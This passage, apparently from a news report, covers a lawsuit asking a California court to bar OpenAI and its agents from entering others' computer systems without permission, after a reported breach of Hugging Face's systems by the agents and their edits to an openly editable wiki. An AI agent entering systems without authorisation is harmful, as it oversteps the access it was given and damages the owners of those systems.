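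In the most direct attempt to stop the agents themselves, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court on 29 September to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI considers the suit "completely without merit", while accepting that the Hugging Face breach was serious. Even if the court granted the order, it would be unclear how it applied to public pages. The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but DSEWiki lets anyone edit, and its owners never had a reason to say whether "anyone" included software.
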